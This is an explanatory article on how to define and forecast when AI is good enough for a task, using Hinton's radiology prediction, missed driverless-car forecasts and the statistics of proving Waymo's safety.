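# Defining and predicting when AI is good enough for a task

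## What it means for AI to be good enough for a task

A sufficiency threshold is the set of conditions under which an artificial intelligence (AI) system counts as good enough for a task. Anyone who forecasts when AI will drive a car, read an X-ray or do an office job relies on such a threshold, often without writing it down. Instead, they name an ability and a year, and when the year comes, people disagree about whether the forecast came true because its wording allows several readings. A well-known forecast about radiology, now ten years old, illustrates the problem.

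### Hinton's radiology forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. (Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, in this case medical images.) The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers shared the stage and that nobody objected. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes Hinton making the same forecast but adding that it "might be ten years."

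The five years ended in 2021. That September, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence on AI for reading mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen women without symptoms. Reading them is repetitive and ends in a yes-or-no decision, which makes it about as favourable a task for AI as medicine offers. Three large studies, covering 79,910 women, had compared 36 AI systems with radiologists' original decisions. Of these systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists who reached a consensus. In five small laboratory studies, AI was more accurate than a single radiologist, but these studies covered only 1,086 women and Freeman and colleagues rated them at high risk of bias.

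A year later, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, cited Hinton's forecast as the reason for a different test. They ran a commercial AI tool through ten mock versions of one part of the examination that British radiologists must pass. In this part, candidates have 35 minutes to report on 30 X-rays and must get at least 27 right. The tool passed two of the ten mock exams when the researchers left out the images it could not process, and none when they counted those images as wrong. The 26 newly qualified radiologists who sat the same exams passed four of the ten on average. The five-year forecast therefore failed even on its narrowest reading, as a claim about looking at pictures.

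The number of radiologists in the US rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* reports an economist's lower estimate of about 10% over the last ten years. It also reports an average salary of $571,000 in 2025 and 1,470 job postings open for more than 60 days. Contrary to Hinton's advice, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Gans.

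Hinton has conceded much of this. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called it a bad prediction and gave two reasons. Demand for scans grows as the price falls, so when AI makes reading faster and cheaper, hospitals do more scans. He had also misjudged the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and spent his working life interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists giving an opinion on a few tricky ones and doing the rest of their work as before.

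### The four parts of a threshold

"Do better than radiologists" doesn't specify the task, the setting, the standard or the evidence. If a forecaster specifies all four, other people can check whether AI has met the threshold.

In radiology, the task could be reading a scan or doing a radiologist's whole job. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI will perform the diagnosis from his prescription to stop training people, and points out that only the prediction fell within Hinton's expertise. Diagnosis takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on supervising examinations, discussing results with the treating doctors, teaching, and checking which scans colleagues have ordered. A radiologist reading a scan reports whatever is there. Most radiology models answer only one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT contains lung nodules, so a model could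 be better than any radiologist at finding nodules and still be unable to read the rest of the scan.

Whether AI is good enough also depends on the setting. Nearly half the women in the five small studies that favoured AI had cancer (520 of 1,086), because researchers add positive cases to test sets to have enough of them to study. Real screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Suppose a system catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. In a test set of 1,000 women, half of them with cancer, it flags 450 women with cancer and 50 without, so 90% of its flags are right. Among 10,000 women at a screening clinic, 80 of whom have cancer, the same system flags 72 women with cancer and 992 without, so only about 7% of its flags are right and the clinic would have to call back nearly a thousand healthy women.

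The standard could be an average practitioner, the best available humans or a fixed error rate, and the choice can determine whether an AI model counts as good enough. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of 50 difficult cases, qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best general-purpose AI model 30%. Within months a newer model from Google reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, which is better than the trainees but still far below the specialists. Both results date from 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. A fixed mark avoids the question of which humans to use, but someone still has to choose the mark. Shelmerdine and colleagues kept the real examination's 90% pass mark, and the average radiologist failed six of their ten exam papers, which were probably harder than the real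 thing. Averages can also hide unusual errors. Knowable Magazine points out that a system that is more reliable than a skilled radiologist overall will still make some mistakes that no radiologist would.

The last thing to specify is the evidence, meaning what observation would settle the matter and when it will be made. AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton's forecast as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021, but Hinton's claim was that AI would do better than radiologists, not that it would replace them. In 2021 the two tests gave the same result, since AI was also behind on accuracy. For the ten-year version of the forecast, they have started to diverge. In April 2026 the head of New York's public hospital system said that AI is now "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancers, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI*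 (2026). In November 2026 Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* gave results for models that draft a report on the entire examination, which most earlier tools could not do. The company ran the models on more than 237,000 past CT and X-ray examinations and had panels of radiologists judge a sample of the findings without knowing which came from the AI. Rates of serious error in the AI drafts were comparable to or lower than those in the original reports. The ten-year forecast therefore clearly missed on employment but is a much closer call on accuracy, and nobody in 2016 agreed on a test that could decide the accuracy question.

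### Why a test score need not carry over

A hospital is an open environment, meaning that it changes over time and nobody can list in advance every situation that will come up. Patients arrive with new combinations of illnesses, and staff replace the scanners. Public roads are also open environments, which is a large part of why driverless cars are hard to develop. A test set, by contrast, is a closed list of cases from particular places and years. An AI system's score on it predicts later performance only to the extent that later cases resemble those in the test set.

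Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that that assumption can fail. They trained a model on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

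Part of the reason was that the model could use the hospital an image came from as a clue to whether the patient had pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could identify which of the two had produced an image more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test. To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times more common at one hospital than at the other. Scores rose at those two hospitals but not in Indiana, where knowing how common pneumonia was at the other two didn't help.

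*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Seventy of them did worse there, and 21 lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 44 lost less than 0.05 or nothing at all, so an algorithm's original test score is still evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. That score tends to be too high, and the review found no feature of a study that predicted by how much.

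Rare cases are a separate difficulty. The tool that Shelmerdine and colleagues examined could detect seven kinds of abnormality. One of the X-rays showed Paget's disease, a bone disorder outside those seven. Of the 26 radiologists, 25 recognised it, but the tool marked the image as normal. Each such condition is uncommon, but there are so many that together they turn up often enough to matter, which forecasters call the long tail. A radiologist who meets something unfamiliar can ask a colleague, and an AI system would need some equivalent, such as a reliable signal that a case lies beyond its competence. The second version of the RadLE test checks for such a signal. Many of the models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

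### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even a complete threshold defines only one kind of event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three events that forecasts tend to conflate, in a report for the research organisation RAND titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Capability arrives when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products or everyday working routines include that ability. Transformation begins when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states.

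Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will be capable of something, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. An AI researcher might predict artificial general intelligence, which for Sarma and colleagues means roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, by 2030. An economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may also be right, because transformation can come long after capability. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors took two to four decades to follow. The gap between capability and deployment, at least, can be short, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long as earlier technologies did. They also doubt that laboratory tests can establish the broadest capabilities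 at all, so the date when AI reaches them may be harder to determine than the dates of deployment and transformation.

In radiology, AI's capability, its deployment and its effect on jobs have not moved together. AI is good enough to read some kinds of scan, and its ability to read others is debatable. It has mostly been deployed alongside a radiologist, partly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The New York hospital chief said that his system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted it. The effect on jobs has so far been the opposite of what Hinton had in mind, because scanning increased as reading became cheaper.

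Gans argues that if an occupation as exposed to AI as radiology is thriving, people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. This inference seems too hasty. For most of the decade, AI could not outperform radiologists at reading scans, so their full employment in 2021 or 2023 is weak evidence about what happens once it can. Hinton's point about elasticity also weakens the inference. He expects call centres to fare much worse because cheaper answers to billing questions will not make people ask many more of them.

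Forecasts of all these events usually give a median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event has happened. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. That leaves a 50% chance that such machines arrive later or never. A range shows how sure the forecaster is. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2080 is very unsure, and an arrival in 2035 would not prove them wrong.

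## Forecasts of when driverless cars would arrive

Between 2012 and 2021, technology executives, carmakers and government officials predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Almost all of the predicted dates have passed, so anyone can check the forecasts against what happened. The table lists some of the best known. Elon Musk's forecasts come from his interviews, posts and calls with investors, and Ford's from its press release. Gizmodo (2021) and Rinehart's *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (2024) look back at several of the others.

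| Who | When | What they promised | By | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 | Missed. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened to the public in October 2020 |
| Nissan | 2013 | A driverless car on sale that can handle city traffic | 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | 2014 | Get in, go to sleep and wake up at your destination | 2019 or 2020 | Missed |
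| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | Missed as worded. Services ran in some American and Chinese cities |
| Musk | 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | 2017 | Missed |
| Foxx | 2016 | Driverless cars in operation across the US | 2021 | Missed. Only the Phoenix area had a public service |
| Ford | 2016 | A fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing | 2021 | Missed. Ford gave up on its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
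| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed. Lyft gave up its own self-driving project that year |
| Musk | 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | 2017 | Missed |
| Musk | 2017 | You can fall asleep in a Tesla | 2019 | Missed |
| Honda | 2017 | A car that drives itself in some conditions, with a human ready to take over | 2020 | Three months late |
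| General Motors | 2018 | Mass-produced cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2019 | Missed |
| Musk | 2018 | Self-driving in essentially all kinds of driving, at least 100% safer than a person | 2019 | Missed |
| Musk | 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed. Tesla had none |
| Musk | 2020 | Full autonomy under all conditions | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk | 2021 | Tesla's software is much safer than the average driver | 2021 | Missed. It still needed a driver watching the road |

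Honda came closest to meeting its forecast, which was the least ambitious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a similar list of twenty predictions by industry executives. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that none of the eighteen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

Forecasters often stated their promises as levels of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but a human watches the road the whole time. A Level 3 car, such as the one Honda sold, drives itself in some conditions, but a human must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits without needing a human to take over, and must bring itself to a safe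 stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can go anywhere a human driver could.

Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather, speeds and times in which a system is designed to work. The domain can be very small. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, used to stop its cars in San Francisco at any hint of fog. In October 2026 Tesla extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Musk explained that the company was still working on not running over pets in the dark, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo's low crash rate likewise applies only to the places and the mostly mild weather in which it drives.

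A forecast of "Level 4 by 2021" is very vague unless the forecaster specifies where and in what conditions the car would drive. Either a shuttle that circles one business park in daylight or a taxi that covers all of California could satisfy it.

### What people meant by "self-driving"

The forecasts in the table use at least four thresholds: a car with no driver in one city the company has mapped, a driverless car a private person can buy, a car that needs no driver anywhere, and driverless cars that make most of a country's trips. Only the first has clearly been met.

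Waymo met it in October 2020, about three years after Brin's date, by opening its service around Phoenix, Arizona, to the public. By 1 September 2026, the company ran a commercial driverless service in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

Tesla followed in 2026. It had started selling rides in Austin in June 2025, but with an employee in the car who could intervene. Musk wanted 500 cars there by the end of that year, and an independent tracker counted 31 in mid-December, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla's published mileage without a safety monitor begins on 22 January 2026. Musk had said in October 2024 that driverless Teslas would be giving paid rides "next year". After a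 decade of misses, he was wrong by only a few weeks, though he had also promised much less than before.

The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November. Tesla also has small fleets of ordinary Model Ys in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to UA.News' *Tesla to roll out Cybercab in Dallas next month*. By mid-November it had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in Texas, more than Waymo's 1,321. But registered cars aren't necessarily carrying riders, so mileage is a better measure of scale. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in September, when Waymo had already passed 200 million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. The service has also been patchy. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of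 Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) reports that a Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a five-mile trip.

Driverless cars are close to private sale, at least in a limited form. In November Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month, with the first deliveries planned for December in the Texas cities where its robotaxis already run. Owners of other Teslas still have to sit behind the wheel and pay attention. The company hopes to lift that requirement for some owners around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). Musk said in January 2017 that every Tesla built since October 2016 had the hardware for Level 4 or 5 automation.

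Nobody claims to have a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere without a human driver. An analyst at S&P Global Mobility, a forecasting firm, describes Level 5 as "essentially perfect replication of human driving" and doesn't expect it soon.

Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*, 2026). Americans make about 1.1 billion vehicle trips a day, according to *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), so Waymo's rides were about one trip in 15,000, far short of most trips in the country.

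### Why the dates slipped

Forecasts were too optimistic partly because people took demonstrations as evidence of reliability. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself, and a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped to stage it. Genuine demonstrations also misled people. In 2004 the US military's research agency DARPA held a driverless race across the desert, and the best of 15 vehicles covered about 7 of the 142 miles. A Stanford team won the race a year later, which made it easy to imagine progress continuing at that speed. Waymo dates its first fully driverless ride on public roads to 2015, but it took five more years to open a service to the public and over five more to reach half a million rides a week. Even if Musk's coast-to-coast trip had happened, its roughly 3,000 miles would have been far too few to establish how often the car crashes.

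Driverless cars that worked in demonstrations still had to handle many rare situations before they could operate as a service. A 2017 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, quoted by Gizmodo, predicted that Level 4 cars would probably appear within five years, in specific places and for specific uses. It added that validating them might take years because they had to meet "a significant number of uncommon situations." That is roughly what happened. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rinehart recounts that investigators found Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

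Rare situations still cause trouble once a service is running. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm. Waymo had planned for a single dark light but not for thousands in one day. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were late and stationary cars blocked junctions.

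In 2018, The Verge quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" rather than building AI that can handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, replied that this gave up the original promise that the cars would fit into streets as they are. In practice, the companies simplified the problem by restricting where the cars drive and keeping humans on call.

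Money and publicity explain some of the optimism. Investors had put at least $160 billion into driverless vehicles by late 2022, according to one estimate that Rinehart cites, and companies that are raising money or selling software upgrades benefit from predicting an early date. The Insurance Information Institute, which did not sell cars, said in 2013 that truly autonomous vehicles would need 15 to 20 years to populate American roads, and it is too early to tell whether that forecast was right. But Foxx and Business Insider did not sell cars either, and they were still optimistic. Business Insider expected 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. Perhaps they believed the companies. Cost cutting caused some of the delay, as Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volkswagen all abandoned their projects between 2020 and 2022.

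Regulation is the weakest of the usual explanations. Musk often added that regulators might need another year or more after Tesla had solved the problem. But Arizona had passed laws to attract driverless cars, and 15 states enacted 18 laws on them in 2018. Waymo was carrying passengers in Arizona by 2020, so a rival with a working driverless car could have done the same. In October 2026 Tesla's head of AI said that the software, not only regulation, was limiting the rollout. Rules matter more for cars without pedals, because US safety standards assume a human driver. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox needed a federal exemption before it could charge for rides in its purpose-built vehicles, and regulators are investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab complies with the standards.

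### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, near the height of the optimism, Brooks published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they are wrong only if it happens sooner. Someone who expects slow progress therefore gets credit even for things that never happen. Even allowing for this, his record on driverless cars is far better than the industry's.

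| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks counts it as correct. Waymo opened around Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct. Waymo reached 10 cities in early 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly correct. Waymo serves 13 metropolitan areas |
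| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Disputed. Waymo has offered something very like it in San Francisco since 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

Brooks was sometimes too optimistic. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in "grave danger."

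Brooks's prediction for 2032 looks too pessimistic. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he predicted, eight years early. But he doesn't mark himself wrong because, he says, passengers cannot choose the exact pickup and drop-off spots as freely as with a human driver, and remote workers help the cars when they get stuck. Nobody outside Waymo knows how often they help, but Brooks says people believe it is every few miles.

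In calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (2026), on the forum Hacker News, a reader called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. But a disengagement means that the car stopped driving itself. A remote worker who looks at a camera image and tells the car to go around a truck does not cause one, so the two numbers could both be right. SAE's standard also separates remote assistance, in which the car still does the driving, from remote driving, in which a person steers from elsewhere. Waymo's remote workers only assist, while Tesla's can also take the controls, and two of Tesla's test cars hit things while being driven remotely.

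By SAE's definition, then, Waymo's cars are Level 4 and the prediction for 2032 was wrong. Brooks has since moved towards that definition. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he relaxes "driverless" to include services with remote operators, because the world had "changed out from under" him, and says his 50-city prediction is safe even under the looser definition. He cannot fairly relax the word for that prediction and keep it strict for the 2032 prediction. His objection is stronger on economic grounds. Remote staff, cleaners and gig workers who shut doors left open by passengers all cost money, and the point of removing the driver was to make rides cheap.

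### Forecasts still open

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey of more than 300 AI experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. One question avoids most of the ambiguity described above by asking what percentage of US ride-hailing trips will be in vehicles classified as SAE Level 4 or above. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was 20% among experts, 12% among members of the public and 8% among superforecasters.

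A reasonable guess for the share today is about 1%, though no official figure exists. The 0.27% figure counted only Waymo, which was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late October 2024, so the whole market must have been around 55 million rides a week. Waymo's March 2026 figure of half a million rides a week would be about 0.9% of that. If Waymo has since reached the 4 million trips a month in Herger's headline, the share is nearer 1.7%. Young and colleagues assume a much larger market of about 20 million rides a day, which would put the March share below 0.4%, but their number doesn't fit the institute's starting point.

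Starting from 1% at the end of 2026, the share would have to slightly more than double every year for four years to reach the experts' forecast of 20%. It would have to grow by nearly 90% a year to reach the public's 12%, and by nearly 70% a year to reach the superforecasters' 8%. Waymo's weekly rides more than doubled between October 2024 and October 2025, so none of these growth rates is absurd. The experts' median forecast of 7.3% for 2027 is less plausible, because it would take about a sevenfold rise in one year.

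In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Reynolds, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that he reached 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030 by doubling the 0.27% every year. He thinks the experts expect driverless cars to spread as fast as AI improves, whereas a company has to build cars and deal with regulators city by city. He also worried that an accident could cause a backlash, and one year without growth makes a big difference to a forecast that assumes yearly doubling. Waymo had such a setback in May 2026, when it took its cars off freeways after safety incidents.

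Waymo's falling share in its older markets gives some reason for caution. Between January and June 2026, its share of ride-hailing spending within its service areas fell from 16% to 15% in San Francisco, from 17% to 15% in Los Angeles and from 19% to 16% in Phoenix, according to Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*. The firm that compiled the data warns that expanding into new neighbourhoods can temporarily lower the share. But if Waymo levels off near 15% even where people know it best, a national share of 20% by 2030 would require other companies to grow very quickly or prices to fall a long way.

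Other forecasters have set different thresholds. S&P Global expects robotaxis to provide about 10% of shared rides in the US by 2030 and to draw level with human drivers by 2041, according to Money.bg's *Хиляди съкратени на Запад карат за Uber* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, with high costs slowing the spread. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) counts all driving, not just taxi rides, and its forecast will almost certainly fail. Forecasters look much further ahead for cars that need no driver anywhere, known as Level 5. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Will at least 95% of all new road vehicles with 4+ wheels* (2024) asks whether nearly all new vehicles sold in the US in 2075 will be Level 5. The 48 people who have answered put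 the chance at 94%.

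## How many miles show that a driverless car is safe enough

Waymo's driverless cars injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. It is harder to establish whether they also kill fewer people, because deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles produce only a handful. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how many miles it would take to support each kind of claim. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

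### Miles without a death

The simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Suppose its cars are involved in deaths at a constant rate of r per mile, and that one death doesn't make another more likely. Over n miles the expected number of deaths is rn, and the chance of having none is exp(−rn). A fleet that drives n miles without a death either has a rate below r or has been lucky. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the fleet must drive so far that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of that much luck:

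exp(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

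The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death during the test raises the requirement from about 3/r to 4.7/r, and a second raises it to 6.3/r. Even then, passing the test shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose the cars really are 20% safer than people. Over a distance in which human drivers would kill N people, the cars would kill 0.8N on average. The actual count varies by chance, typically by about the square root of 0.8N. For a test to tell the cars apart from human drivers with 95% confidence and 80% power, the gap of 0.2N has to be about 2.5 times that variation. Power is the chance that a car that really is 20% safer will pass the test.

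Solving for N gives about 124. The fleet has to drive about 11 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would kill 124 people and the safer cars would kill 99. Because the formula squares the gap, smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. If the cars are only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

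| What the driving should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than humans', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than humans' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, they would need to drive a little under 600 million miles, according to a direct calculation with the Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events).

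Kalra and Paddock add that even these figures are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better. They correctly concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Waymo instead opened a commercial service in a small area and gathered most of its miles while carrying passengers.

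### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 82%.

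| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Death | about 6 | 2 | uncertain |

The difference in the first row is too large to be due to chance. A count of 182 could easily have come out 27 higher or lower, but not 841 higher. The difference would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high. Waymo has also driven well over the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said were needed to show a 20% reduction in injuries, so the mileage would have been enough even if the cars had reduced injuries by much less.

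The last row needs a different source because Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it hasn't driven enough miles for one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles in Waymo's metropolitan areas. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

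Waymo's driverless cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026. In January 2025, a multi-car collision in San Francisco killed one person and hit an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after running into the back of another Waymo. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were the same as the human rate, it would still have had about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. That is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% standard. A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the count ends. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw his body into the side of an empty Waymo, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. With three fatal crashes, Waymo would need roughly 350 million miles to show that its rate is lower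 than the human one, compared with about 285 million with two.

Leaving out the three because Waymo was apparently not at fault would make it look better than it is, since the human figure also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. Deaths also may not fall by 95% just because serious injuries did. Two of Waymo's three or so serious crashes seem to have been fatal, compared with roughly one in ten for human drivers. That is far too few crashes to show that Waymo's serious crashes are deadlier, but it doesn't support assuming an equal fall in deaths either.

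### How the human benchmark is built

The 0.67 comes from crash reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The 3.77 is an estimate that depends on several choices.

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where the cars operate, keeping only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than suburbs. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it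 should.

In the last step, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and the reductions in those are at least as large.

The weighting by district is more debatable, because its effect is harder to see. In San Francisco the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, and the city accounts for over half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in the San Francisco area at 1.27, but they used the whole urban area, didn't give extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives most, and added nothing for unreported crashes. The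 San Francisco benchmark is therefore the part of the 82% estimate most open to question.

Across all cities, Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 55% lower. This is a rough lower bound on the difference, because Waymo's figure includes minor injuries that people would often not report.

### Peer-reviewed and independent comparisons

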